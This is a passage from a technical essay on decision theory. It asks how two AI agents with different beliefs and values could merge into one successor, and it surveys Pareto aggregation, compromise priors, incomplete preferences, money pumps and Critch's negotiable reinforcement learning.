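Pivato and Tchouante conclude that combining values is an ethical problem, combining beliefs is a separate epistemic one, and one theorem need not solve both. They therefore prove a theorem for each. The first uses a Pareto condition limited to bets on events about which even people with very different beliefs will nearly agree. For example, A and B may disagree about how deep the groundwater lies, but both will give about a 10% chance that the ninth decimal place of its depth in metres is a 7. This condition implies that the successor's utility function is a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, but it does not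 constrain the prior. The second theorem is limited to options with two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks the same way. If each party has a single prior, the theorem implies that the successor's prior is a weighted average of theirs, but it does not constrain the utilities.

The parties could adopt the first condition without the second. They could then choose the prior by whatever method suited the question, but they would still have to agree on one.

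### Whether the parties would accept it

In the safe example, the geometric average does slightly worse than the linear average, which already failed to get the AIs to merge. If the AIs spread their remaining 5% over the other combinations in the same way, the geometric average gives each guess a probability of about 45%, so a try is worth about 1.34 utils. The successor again keeps both dollars, and both AIs refuse to merge.

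The successor's behavior looks sensible to someone judging from outside. Mongin addresses the argument about spurious unanimity to such a person, a policy-maker or a moral observer. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler support their own argument with an example from the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, in which someone consults a panel of experts about how likely and how desirable various results are. Raiffa thought it right to average the experts' probabilities and utilities, even if this led to an option that every expert liked less than an alternative. But the person consulting the experts doesn't need their consent, whereas a merger needs the consent of its parties, because they own the resources and each can walk away.

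Telling A that its agreement with B is spurious gives A no reason to become less sure of its guess. A can accept that one of them must be mistaken and still think it is B. Mongin allows for this by distinguishing the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, the principle that citizens' unanimous decisions should be carried out because they made them. He thinks spurious agreements are a difficulty for democratic sovereignty but do not overturn it. Gilboa and colleagues also don't say that the duel should not take place, only that the gentlemen's unanimity cannot justify it. These arguments show that a successor with a compromise prior may reasonably overrule its makers, but they don't give the makers a reason to build one.

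The parties may instead accept the compromise prior because refusing could leave them worse off. Each party has to predict what the successor will do, judge that by its own beliefs, and compare the result with its outside option. It can do this without believing the successor's prior. Suppose that merging would save each AI s utils in guards and lawyers. Each would get 2 + s from a successor that leaves the safe alone and 2.7 from acting independently, so each will merge if s is more than 0.7, even if it finds the prior absurd.

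In the desert, the successor lays the pipeline if it puts the chance of groundwater below 25%. A linear average that gives A's prior a 9% share puts the chance just below that threshold. A thinks this estimate is far too low but accepts because it still prefers the pipeline to a fight. With equal shares, either kind of average leads to wells, which B would accept only if its outside option were below 0.16. The gap between a party's prior and the successor's matters only when it changes the successor's decisions.

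Two AIs may both accept a merger even when, by their own estimates, a better one is possible. If each AI saves 1 util by merging, it gets 3 from the compromise successor, but it would expect 3.7 from a machine that tried both combinations. An observer would say that at least one of them is mistaken to expect the extra 0.7. Each AI would agree, but would assume that the other is the mistaken one. They would settle for the compromise only if they could not build the machine that tries both combinations, or could not trust it.

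### Sharing the gains and making side bets

When the parties want shares of something divisible, they can sometimes use a single prior without giving anything up. In *The theory of syndicates*, Robert Wilson (1968) studied when a group that makes a joint decision under uncertainty and divides the payoff behaves like one person with one utility function and one set of probabilities.

*Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited* (Amershi and Stoeckenius, 1981) illustrates the idea with two people who both have logarithmic utility for money, so doubling a person's share always adds the same amount of utility. To adapt the example to A and B, suppose the two AIs have a common fund of 100, and each will spend its share on its own project elsewhere. They can leave the fund alone or invest it in a mine, which will turn it into 200 if the mine succeeds and 70 if it fails. A gives the mine a 75% chance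 of success and B gives it 20%.

They could split the proceeds equally, or they could add side bets by dividing the proceeds of each outcome in proportion to the probabilities they gave it. If the mine succeeds, the split is 75 to 20, so A gets 79% of the money. If it fails, the split is 25 to 80, so B gets 76%. The table shows the guaranteed sum that each party would value as much as each plan.

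| Plan | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the fund alone, split equally | 50 | 50 |
| Invest in the mine, split equally | 77 | 43 |
| Invest in the mine, with side bets | 90 | 51 |

B expects the mine to fail and would reject it under an equal split. With the side bets, B expects to do slightly better than if they left the fund alone, because it gets most of the money if the mine fails.

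The successor can choose between projects here by using the plain average of the two priors. Let x be the total money in one of the possible results, let a and b be the probabilities that A and B give that result, and let k be A's share of the money. The result adds the following to the sum of their expected utilities:

a log(kx) + b log((1 − k)x) = (a + b) log x + a term that does not contain x.

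The last term is the same for every project, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The rest is twice the expected logarithm of the total, calculated with the average prior. The successor gives the mine a 47.5% chance of success and invests. No other combination of project and division would be better for both parties according to each party's own beliefs.

This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, because the successor uses the single prior only to choose the project. If it also used that prior to divide the money, it would split every result equally, and B would do better by keeping half of the original fund. The parties therefore have to write the side bets into the agreement. Under Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler's test, an outside observer should disregard these bets because the parties' beliefs are incompatible.

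According to Wilson's theorem, a group whose members have different beliefs acts like one person if and only if the shares are linear, meaning that, for any given state of the world, each member gets a fixed sum (possibly zero or negative) plus a fixed percentage of the total. Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983), in *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, corrected this by showing that linear shares are sufficient but not always necessary. The 1981 draft has a counterexample with three members. Two have logarithmic utility and different beliefs, and together they act like one person who holds the average of those beliefs. The third has a different attitude to risk but happens to believe exactly that average, and so doesn't disagree with the other two taken together. All three can therefore act as one person even though their shares are not linear. Linear shares are necessary when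 there are only two parties and they disagree, or when a group of any size must act like one person whatever its members believe.

Whether linear shares are efficient depends on the parties' attitudes to risk. Gollier (2003), in *Who should we believe?*, restates Wilson's condition in terms of risk tolerance, or how large a gamble someone is willing to take. Each party's risk tolerance must rise linearly with its wealth, at the same rate for everyone. If all the parties have logarithmic utility, the efficient prior is an arithmetic average. If they all have the same utility function and would take the same gambles however rich they were, the efficient prior is the geometric average. In general, the beliefs of the more risk-tolerant parties count for more, because those parties bear more of the risk. So for parties who can bet with each other, the choice between the two averages depends on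 their attitudes to risk, and Dietrich's argument about updating does not settle it.

If the condition fails, there may be no suitable prior. Amershi and Stoeckenius replace one of the two logarithmic utilities with a square-root utility, which makes that person's risk tolerance rise twice as fast with wealth. As the fund grows, this person takes on more of the risk and their beliefs gain influence, so the group's probabilities would have to change with the amount of money at stake.

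Wilson's result also requires each party to value its share in the same way whatever happens. That is reasonable for money to spend elsewhere, but not for the original choice between wells and a pipeline. The parties disagree about groundwater, and without it the trees that B gets from the wells would die, so B's share would be worth less to it.

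## Leaving the successor's preferences incomplete

A successor with a compromise prior ranks every pair of options, and some of its rankings contradict those of both parties. The parties could instead build a successor that prefers one option to another only when both of them do, and leaves other pairs unranked. An unranked pair differs from a tie, which a small improvement to either option would break. If A wants to use a desert for telescopes and B wants to use it for a forest, adding one more telescope to A's plan would still leave the two plans unranked.

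The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a theory of this kind, and so did Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish, who proved the theorem about Dick and Jane. The two theories differ over what the successor should keep from each party's outlook, and in the safe example this difference can determine whether the AIs merge.

### Paired and separate sets

Levi's successor has a set of priors and a set of utility functions. It prefers one option to another only if the first is better under every combination of a prior and a utility function. Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish combine each party's prior only with that party's utility function, so two parties supply two pairs.

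The table shows both designs applied to the safe, where each AI assigns 90% probability to its own guess and 5% to the other's. It lists the expected utility of the successor's four options under each combination of beliefs and values.

| Beliefs and values | Try neither | Only A's guess | Only B's guess | Try both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's beliefs, A's values | 2 | 2.7 | 2 | 2.7 |
| B's beliefs, B's values | 2 | 2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
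| A's beliefs, B's values | 2 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| B's beliefs, A's values | 2 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.15 |

The paired set contains only the first two rows. Trying both guesses ranks above trying neither in each row, so the successor prefers it too, and each AI gets the 2.7 it expected from acting alone. This is one way to build the "irrational" machine that Dai thought two rational AIs might agree on. The successor also prefers trying both to trying just one, if one party's preference is enough when the other is indifferent. It cannot rank trying only A's guess against trying only B's, because A prefers the first and B the second. This gap does no harm if the successor can try both. If the plaque allowed only one try, the successor's preferences would not determine which guess to use.

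Levi's sets contain all four rows. In the third row, someone with B's values thinks B's guess is almost certainly wrong and would much rather keep the dollar. Neither AI holds this combination of views, but including it removes the preference for trying both over trying neither. With separate sets, the successor cannot rank any of the four options against another.

Something similar happens with Dick and Jane. Their separate sets contain all four corners of the box, including Dick's belief about E with Jane's value for r. Under that combination, the improved gamble F beats G only if the improvement is greater than 0.03. For smaller improvements, Levi's successor leaves F and G unranked, although Dick and Jane both prefer F. This failure is milder than the midpoint successor's, which preferred G when the improvement was below 0.015. The paired set has no such failure, but it would lose a preference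 Dick and Jane share if it also included the beliefs and values of a third Bayesian agent that isn't a copy of either. By the 1989 theorem, any such agent would disagree with them about some pair of gambles on which they agree.

There is still a case for the mixed rows. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* considers parties who suspect that their beliefs may be wrong and so compare options using each other's beliefs as well as their own. If they still agree after doing this, their agreement doesn't depend on who believes what. Levi's successor keeps exactly these agreements and drops the spurious ones, including the one about the safe. An outside observer might welcome that, but the AIs would not, since each thinks the other's guess is wrong and doesn't want to give up its own try because of it.

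### Many priors and one utility function

With the paired set, the successor is undecided about values as well as beliefs. It cannot rank a desert full of telescopes against a desert full of trees, even when nothing is uncertain. Economists have mostly studied a more decisive agent, with a single utility function and a set of priors. This agent ranks one option at least as high as another if the first has at least as much expected utility under every prior in the set. It can therefore rank all certain outcomes, and has gaps only where its priors disagree.

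In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) worked out what the Pareto condition requires of such a successor when the parties may also have sets of priors. Its utility function must be a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and each of its priors must be one that every party with a positive weight considers plausible. In their example, the European Commission evaluates a climate policy. The French government puts the chance of 4°C of warming under this policy at 10% to 50%, and the British government puts it at 40% to 60%. The Commission may then use only probabilities from 40% to 50%.

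To see why, suppose the Commission also considered 55% plausible. Take a choice that affects only France, between a certain benefit worth 0.52 and a bet worth 1 if the warming reaches 4°C and 0 if it doesn't. France values the bet at 0.5 at most, so it prefers the certain benefit, and Britain is indifferent. The Commission should therefore prefer the certain benefit. But at 55% the bet is worth 0.55, so the Commission would leave the two options unranked. It must stop treating 55% as plausible, unless it gives France no weight. A choice that affects only Britain rules out probabilities below 40% in the same way. The argument requires each party to have something at stake that no other party cares about, as A does with telescopes and B with trees.

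Overlapping ranges like these can arise when the parties have different but compatible evidence, or when they start from a common model that neither fully trusts. But if the parties have different exact priors, there is no overlap. Danan and colleagues show that the successor must then copy one party, even if it is allowed to hold many priors. A gives groundwater a 75% chance and B gives it 20%, so letting their successor hold a set of priors with a single utility function doesn't help them.

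The line between plausible and implausible priors may be too sharp. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, by the economist Kensei Nakamura, looks at agents whose priors are plausible to different degrees. Each prior has an allowance, which is zero for the most plausible priors and grows as they become less plausible. An agent ranks one option at least as high as another if, under every prior, the first falls short of the second by no more than that prior's allowance. An implausible prior can therefore block this ranking only if the first option falls far short under it.

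Nakamura proves that the successor's allowance for each prior must be at least as large as each party's allowance multiplied by that party's weight. Suppose A considers a 20% chance of groundwater most plausible, B considers 21% most plausible, and each party's allowance for a probability is the distance between that probability and the party's own figure. With equal weights, the successor's allowance must be at least 0.0025 everywhere, because every probability is at least half a percentage point from one of the two figures. But an agent with an allowance of 0.0025 everywhere would regard a guaranteed loss of that size as no loss, so Nakamura's definition requires the allowance to be zero somewhere. The successor must therefore ignore one of the parties, although both find almost the same probabilities plausible. It can give weight to every party only if they all consider at least one of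 the same priors most plausible.

Agents with such allowances may also have intransitive preferences. Because small allowances add up, they can rank option A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, without ranking A at least as high as C. A transitive successor can have only priors that every party with weight considers most plausible.

Danan and colleagues also prove a more permissive theorem by weakening the Pareto condition. Under the weaker condition, the successor must respect an agreement only if the parties' utility functions match, apart from scale, over all the outcomes at stake. It may then use any weighted average of priors, each of which at least one party considers plausible. The Commission could use any probability from 10% to 60%, even if the French range shrank to between 10% and 30%, leaving no overlap.

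For the AIs with the safe, this permits a successor that has every average of their two priors and adds their utilities with equal weights. Every average gives the two guesses a combined probability of 95%, so trying both is worth 3 × 0.95 = 2.85 in total, while keeping both dollars is worth 4. The successor therefore prefers to keep the dollars under all its priors, even though both AIs want to try the guesses. Having many priors makes a successor less sure of the facts, but it will still overrule its makers if its single utility function combines their values in a way that favours the same option whatever the facts are.

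### When the parties withhold judgement

Parties with incomplete preferences can also agree in not being ready to endorse an option. *Reservation of Judgment* covers these cases with an extra condition that the successor may rank one option at least as high as another only if some party does. This condition is very restrictive when the parties have sets of priors, although it seems modest and, in the usual setting of one prior per party, amounts to the Pareto condition for strict preferences.

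The paper gives the example of two politicians, Ann and Bob, who have to choose between a reform and the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world the reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70, and in the other it gives Ann −70 and Bob 30. Both think the first state has a probability between 0.2 and 0.8, so they have the same set of priors.

| Probability of the first state | Reform for Ann | Reform for Bob | Average |
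|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −50 | 10 | −20 |
| 0.5 | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| 0.8 | 10 | −50 | −20 |

Ann cannot say that the status quo is at least as good as the reform, because at 0.8 the reform is better for her. Bob cannot either, because at 0.2 it is better for him. By the extra condition, their successor must not say so. But a successor that gives them equal weights values the reform at −20 in both states, so it prefers the status quo whatever its priors. Other weights may avoid the problem for this pair of options, but it then arises for another pair, unless the parties have the same single prior. If their shared set contains more than one prior, as Ann and Bob's does, the successor's utility function must be that of one party, the dictator. If the successor must also satisfy the ordinary Pareto condition, its priors must be exactly the dictator's too.

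The paper treats Ann and Bob's agreement as another case of spurious unanimity, even though they have the same set of priors.

Withholding judgement causes less trouble when the parties agree about all the probabilities and are unsure only of their own values. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026) imposes the same condition in this setting. Suppose A hasn't decided how to trade off radio dishes against optical telescopes, and B hasn't decided between oaks and pines. If each is considering two utility functions, there are four ways to pair one of A's with one of B's. The successor must have at least one weighted sum for each pair, and this doesn't force either party to be a dictator. Under the Pareto condition alone, the successor could keep a weighted sum for only one pair, which would settle questions that A and B had left open.

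A similar repair works for beliefs if the condition applies only where the parties' values match. Suppose the reform now gives both politicians 30 in the first state and −70 in the second, so it is worth having only if the first state has a probability of at least 0.7. Ann puts this probability at 0.6 to 0.8, and Bob at 0.2 to 0.3, so neither endorses the reform. The more permissive theorem of Danan and colleagues would still allow a successor that endorses the reform because its only prior is 0.8. The repaired condition rules this out by requiring the successor to have at least one prior between 0.3 and 0.6.

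The impossibility results for sets of priors all concern a successor with a single utility function. They don't apply to the paired set, which has a utility function for each party. A successor that uses the paired set ranks one option at least as high as another exactly when every party does, so it satisfies both the Pareto condition and the condition about withheld judgements. However, it leaves far more options unranked.

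### Choosing between unranked options

Once a successor with a paired set has discarded every option that it ranks below another, its preferences don't determine which of the remaining options to choose. For any two of these, either both parties are indifferent or they disagree about which is better. In the desert, A expects 0.8 from the wells and 0.5 from the pipeline, while B expects 0.16 from the wells and 0.5 from the pipeline. The successor has to build something, so the parties need to give it a further rule for choosing.

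The parties could name a default, which the successor abandons only for something they both prefer. An obvious candidate is the outside option, which in the desert is a fight worth 0.3 to each party. Both prefer the pipeline to a fight, but B does not prefer the wells to a fight, so the successor lays the pipeline. This works because the pipeline is the only option that both prefer to the default. If the pipeline could follow two routes, one worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B and the other the reverse, both parties would prefer either route to a fight, and the default would not determine which one the successor builds. The parties could name one of the routes as the default, but then they would be bargaining over the route.

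Levi's answer was to use security as a second test and choose the option that is least bad in the worst case. Measured by the lowest expected utility in the set, the wells score 0.16 and the pipeline 0.5, so the paired successor lays the pipeline. The rule never overrides a strict preference that the parties share, because an option that is better under every pair also has a higher minimum. It also helps with Dai's paperclips and staples, where pursuing either goal alone gives one AI nothing and so has a minimum of 0. If both goals are achievable, a fair coin toss between them gives each AI 0.5. A successor using the security rule therefore prefers the coin toss to either goal alone, which, as Dai pointed out, an expected-utility maximiser cannot do.

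With separate sets, security leads to a bad outcome for the AIs in the safe example. Trying neither guess has a minimum of 2, and every other option has a minimum of 0.15, so the successor would keep both dollars, and the AIs therefore refuse to merge.

The security rule also depends on comparing the parties' utilities, whose scales have no natural units. If we multiply all of B's utilities by ten, the wells are worth 0.8 to A and 1.6 to B, and the pipeline is worth 0.5 to A and 5 to B. The wells now have the higher minimum. The parties therefore have to agree on the units, which is as contentious as agreeing on weights.

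A successor with one utility function and many priors avoids this comparison, since the weights have already fixed the units, but it needs a degree of caution. Danan and colleagues show that any transitive way of filling in its gaps, given a mild continuity condition, amounts to scoring each option by

α × (lowest expected utility) + (1 − α) × (highest expected utility),

where α is between 0 and 1 and may vary from option to option. In the desert, with equal weights and every probability of groundwater from 20% to 75%, the wells are worth between 0.48 and 0.70, and the pipeline is worth 0.5. If α is the same for every option, the successor lays the pipeline when α is above about 0.91 and digs wells when it is below. B will therefore argue for caution and A against it. This is the same dispute as the one over a compromise prior, where B needed a share of about 91% to get the pipeline. Averaging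 the priors is in fact one of the ways of filling in the gaps that the formula covers.

The last possibility is a lottery. If the AIs can try only one combination, each would rather toss a fair coin to decide whose to try than try neither. But the odds need not be even, and a stronger party would ask for better ones. A lottery can also leave both parties worse off than another available plan would. Suppose one plan is worth 1 to A and 0 to B, a second is worth 0 to A and 1 to B, and a third is worth 0.6 to each. None of the three is ranked above another, but a coin toss between the first two has an expected value of 0.5 for each party, so both would rather have the third plan for certain.

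So each rule again requires some bargaining, whether over the default, the units, the degree of caution or the odds. Incomplete preferences still keep the successor from acting against both parties, but the parties need another rule to settle nearly every conflict of interest between them.

### Whether others could exploit the successor

Suppose the successor owns the rights to the wells and some spare solar panels worth 0.02 to each party. A merchant offers to swap the pipeline for both. A would lose and B would gain, so the successor's preferences allow the trade. The merchant then offers to return the well rights but keep the panels, in exchange for the pipeline. Now A would gain and B would lose, so the successor's preferences allow this trade too.

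| What the successor holds | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| Wells and panels | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Pipeline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wells without panels | 0.8 | 0.16 |

After two permissible trades, the successor has given up the panels for nothing, and both parties are worse off. The merchant can do the same with whatever else the successor owns. Philosophers call this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022) uses money pumps to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, including completeness.

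How easily the merchant can exploit the successor depends on its rule for choosing between unranked options. If it tosses a fair coin over each offer, it has a 25% chance of losing the panels. If it keeps what it has by default, the merchant can't exploit it, because it accepts only trades that both parties like. But it may miss opportunities. Starting with the wells alone, it would refuse to swap them for the pipeline, even if someone would later have swapped the pipeline for the wells and the panels. Under the security rule, the successor accepts the first trade and refuses the second, since 0.16 is less than 0.5. However, this rule violates the axiom of independence, which requires an agent that is indifferent between paperclips and staples to be indifferent between either one and a coin toss between them. Gustafsson also uses money pumps to defend that axiom.

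Defenders of incomplete preferences reply that the successor only has to remember what it has turned down and never choose an option it ranks below something it gave up earlier. After trading the wells and panels for the pipeline, it would refuse to trade the pipeline for the wells alone. It could also look ahead to where both trades lead and choose a plan that doesn't end with the loss of the panels. Either way, its preferences can stay incomplete without forcing it into a loss.

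Gustafsson replies to this kind of defence in the book *Money-Pump Arguments*. Foresight blocks the standard money pump, but Gustafsson constructs others that work against agents with foresight. Gustafsson also argues that agents cannot satisfactorily escape by being resolute, which means sticking to an earlier plan when their present preferences would let them abandon it. Critics object to the principles behind the money pumps used to argue for completeness. On their reading, these principles require an agent to avoid a situation in which it might later choose something worse and could not gain anything. The critics respond that if the later choice is entirely up to the agent, it can enter the situation and choose something harmless.

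Defenders of incomplete preferences have the better case on the narrow question of whether such preferences lead to sure losses, at least for a machine. Its designers can give it a memory and a rule for using that memory, whereas a person may struggle to stick to a plan. Foresight is harder to provide, because the successor would need to know, or at least estimate, which trades it will be offered, and in a large world it will often be wrong.

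The remedy also gradually closes choices that the successor's preferences leave open, because each option it gives up rules out everything it ranks below that option. This effect is called trammelling. After many offers, the successor may behave much like an agent with complete preferences, with trade-offs that depend on the order in which the offers arrived. It could avoid this dependence by choosing a whole plan at the start, but a reader of the LessWrong post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects in a comment that the post's proposal simply makes all the trammelling happen at the first step. That step matters most to the parties to a merger, because the successor will leave several plans unranked, some better for A and some for B. Neither party will want to hand over its resources before it knows how the successor will choose among them.

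## Letting the evidence shift the weights

A successor that keeps each party's beliefs paired with that party's values never overrides a preference the parties share, but it needs another rule for when they want different things. The AI researcher Andrew Critch derived the rule it must follow if the parties want a Pareto optimal policy. The successor gives each party a weight, judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs, and chooses the option with the highest weighted total. Whenever it observes something, it multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to the observation, so a party that predicts well gains priority for its goals.

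Critch proved the result in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), and Desai, Critch and Russell gave a shorter proof in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They were thinking of two countries building a powerful AI together, or a couple buying a household robot, but the mathematics is the same when the parties are AIs.

### A bet on the colour of a cake

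Both papers use the same example. Alice and Bob own a robot that is about to come across a cake. The robot can give the whole cake to either of them or split it evenly. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. They disagree only about how the cake will look to the robot's sensors. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of a red tint and a 10% chance of a green one, and Bob thinks the reverse. Neither cares about the tint itself.

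| Plan | Worth to Alice | Worth to Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always split the cake | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always give it to Alice | 30 | 0 | 15 |
| Give it to Alice if red, split it if green | 29 | 18 | 23.5 |
| Give it to Alice if red, to Bob if green | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The last plan is a bet on the tint. Each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from an even split. Both prefer the bet because each thinks the chance of winning is above two-thirds. If they both thought the two tints equally likely, they would expect only 15 from the bet and would prefer to split the cake.

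A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out this plan. Suppose Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, whatever the tint. The robot sees the tint before it acts, so Alice and Bob no longer disagree about it. Giving the cake to Alice scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. The robot therefore gives it to Alice if r is above two-thirds, gives it to Bob if r is below one-third, and splits it if r is in between.

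If r is exactly two-thirds, giving Alice the cake ties with splitting it, and the robot could let the tint decide, as in the third plan. But it would still never give Bob the whole cake, so Bob could not expect more than 20. Critch showed that every robot with fixed weights is worse than the bet for at least one owner. If r is strictly between one-third and two-thirds, the robot is worse for both. To carry out the bet, the robot has to give Alice more weight when it sees red and Bob more weight when it sees green.

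### From a weighted sum to a hidden coin

A policy specifies what the successor will do after every series of observations it might make. E₁[U₁] is the utility that party 1 expects from a policy, given its own beliefs, and E₂[U₂] is the corresponding value for party 2. We can plot each policy as a point with these two numbers as its coordinates.

Critch assumes that the successor can make a random choice between two policies at the start and then stick to the one it picked. What a party expects from such a mixture is a weighted average of what it expects from the two policies. The mixtures therefore fill in the straight line between the two points, and all the attainable points together form a shape without dents. The Pareto optimal policies lie on its upper right edge. Because the shape has no dents, we can draw a straight line through any point on that edge and have the whole shape on one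 side of it. The slope of the line gives the weights. In other words, every Pareto optimal policy achieves the highest possible value of

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some w₁ and w₂ that add up to 1, neither of them negative. With equal weights this is the last column of the cake table, where the bet comes first.

The expression resembles Harsanyi's sum, except that each party's expectation uses that party's own prior. Harsanyi's successor adds up the utilities and then takes one expectation, using probabilities that everyone shares.

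We can turn this into a problem for a single ordinary agent that doesn't know how a weighted coin landed. With probability w₁ it came up 1, meaning that the world works as party 1 believes and party 1's utility function is the correct one. With probability w₂ it came up 2, and the same goes for party 2. The agent's expected utility from a policy is w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], the same sum as before. A Pareto optimal policy for the two parties is therefore an optimal policy for this agent.

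Such an agent would learn about the coin from what it observes. By Bayes' rule, its probability that the coin came up 1 is proportional to w₁ times the probability that party 1 gave to the observations so far. Critch's theorem follows directly. A policy is Pareto optimal if and only if, for some starting weights, the successor's choice at every step maximises

w₁ × P₁(o | a) × E₁[U₁ | h, α] + w₂ × P₂(o | a) × E₂[U₂ | h, α].

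The symbols have these meanings:

- h is the history, made up of the successor's observations o and its actions a so far.
- α is the choice it now has to make, which may be a random choice between several actions.
- P₁(o | a) is the probability that party 1 gave at the outset to those observations, supposing that the successor took those actions.
- E₁[U₁ | h, α] is the utility that party 1 expects, by its own beliefs updated on the history, if the successor chooses α now and follows the rest of its policy afterwards.
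- w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights, and the terms for party 2 work in the same way.

The expected utilities depend on what the successor will do later, so we have to solve the problem backwards from its last decision. The probabilities are conditional on the successor's actions, so a party gains no weight by predicting what the successor itself will do.

In the cake example with equal starting weights, a red tint multiplies Alice's weight by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, which gives 0.45 and 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores (0.45 + 0.05) × 20 = 10. The robot makes the same bet whenever Alice's share of the starting weight is between about 18% and 82%.

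Only the ratio of the two probabilities affects how the parties' relative weights change, so an observation that both parties considered equally likely leaves those weights unchanged. If the parties agree about everything the successor might observe, the weights never change. If they share all their beliefs, the result is Harsanyi's sum. The side bets over the mine followed the same rule for a single division of money.

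The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have finished learning from each other. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior and have common knowledge of each other's conclusions. In a December 2020 podcast interview, Daniel Filan raised this result and asked Critch whether rational parties could still disagree once they had finished learning from each other. Critch answered that a shared prior is extremely unrealistic for people, who differ in their genes and cultures. Two AIs trained by different developers on different data might well start from different priors too.

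### The safe and the desert under this rule

In the safe example, the rule produces the machine that Dai's two AIs wanted. If both starting weights are positive, the successor tries both guesses, because each AI would rather have its own guess tried than keep its dollar. If A's guess opens the safe, A's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and B's by 0.05, so the ratio of A's weight to B's becomes 18 times larger. If the weights started equal, A's share rises to about 95%. If neither guess works, the relative weights don't change, because both AIs gave that outcome a 5% chance.

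The weights shift by the same amount if the evidence arrives in pieces. Suppose the successor tries A's combination first and it fails. A had given that failure a 10% chance and B 95%, so the weights shift 9.5 to 1 in B's favour. Then B's combination opens the safe. After the first failure, A gives that success a 50% chance and B about 95%, so the weights shift by another 1.9 to 1. Multiplied together, the two shifts again come to 18 to 1.

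The AIs let the evidence shift the weights, rather than just sharing out the contents of the safe, because the successor will face other conflicts that they can also bet on. Suppose it later finds a machine part that can go to only one of them and is worth 1 to whichever gets it. If a fair coin decides, each expects 0.5. If the part goes to the AI whose guess opened the safe, and a coin decides only when neither guess did, each expects 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.925, so both prefer this arrangement. Before anyone tries the lock, each AI expects to have about 88% of the weight afterwards. These expectations can't both be right, but they give both AIs a reason to agree.

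In the desert example, the successor chooses between wells and a pipeline before it sees any evidence, so the weights haven't moved yet. The rule still changes the outcome, because the successor now judges each party's interests by that party's own beliefs. The successor with the average prior dug wells because it used A's optimism about groundwater to value B's trees, and B refused to merge. With equal weights, Critch's successor averages the 0.8 that A expects from the wells and the 0.16 that B expects, which gives 0.48. The pipeline is worth 0.5, so the successor lays the pipeline and B accepts.

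The margin is small, though. If A's starting weight were above about 53%, the successor would dig wells and B would refuse again. The theorem describes the form of every Pareto optimal policy, including one that serves A alone, but it doesn't determine the starting weights, so the parties have to settle those themselves.

They would do better still if the successor could first drill a cheap test well, then dig wells if it found water and lay the pipeline if it didn't. Before subtracting the cost of the test, A would expect 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725 and B would expect 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56.

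### Why the impossibility theorem does not rule this out

The 1989 theorem implies that a Bayesian agent can respect everything Dick and Jane agree on only if it is a copy of one of them. Critch's successor respects everything they agree on without copying either. With equal weights, it values each gamble at the average of its worth to Dick and its worth to Jane. This gives 0.085 for the improved gamble F and 0.08 for G, so the successor picks F, as Dick and Jane both do.

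To see how the successor avoids the theorem, we can try to work out its prior and its utility function. It assigns a value of 0.2 to a bet that pays the best reward if E happens, so suppose it gives E a 20% chance. It values "r if E happens" at 0.065, the average of Dick's 0.01 and Jane's 0.12. Dividing by 0.2 gives r a value of 0.325 when E happens. The successor values r for certain at 0.25, which leaves 0.185 for "r if E does not happen". Dividing that by 0.8 gives r a value of about 0.23 when E doesn't happen.

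So the successor values r more highly if E happens, although the values Dick and Jane give r don't depend on E. This makes its utility function state-dependent, whereas the 1989 theorem covers only agents with state-independent utilities. The successor's value for r changes because the weights shift. If E happens, Dick's weight is multiplied by 0.1 and Jane's by 0.3. Jane then has three-quarters of the total, so r is worth ¼ × 0.1 + ¾ × 0.4 = 0.325. If E does not happen, Dick has the larger share, so r is worth less.

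The hidden coin is another way to describe the same successor. If we treat the coin as part of the state of the world, r is worth 0.1 when the coin favours Dick and 0.4 when it favours Jane. The successor then has one prior and one utility function over these enlarged states, so it is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser. That protects it from the money pumps that can exploit agents with incomplete preferences.

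Mongin (1998), in *The paradox of the Bayesian experts and state-dependent utility theory*, studied this solution for any number of parties. Without the axiom of state independence, every positively weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities satisfies even the strong Pareto condition. If all the parties share at least one preference, only these sums satisfy it. But Mongin called the solution mathematically trivial and wrote that "Bayesianism vanishes at the same time as the paradox".

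However, the successor's preferences no longer determine its probabilities. We got 20% for E by assuming that the best reward is worth the same whether or not E happens. We could equally say that the successor gives E a 40% chance, and values every reward half as much as we assumed when E happens and a third more when it doesn't. Its choices would be the same. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities*, the 1991 sequel by Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, describes this underdetermination.

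Both the sequel and Mongin then tried to determine the probabilities with a method from the economists Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind. We ask an agent what it would prefer if the events had stated probabilities. Since we know those probabilities, we can infer from the answers how much it values each reward in each state. We then compare these values with its actual preferences to find its actual probabilities. The method assumes that the agent's values in a given state don't depend on the probabilities.

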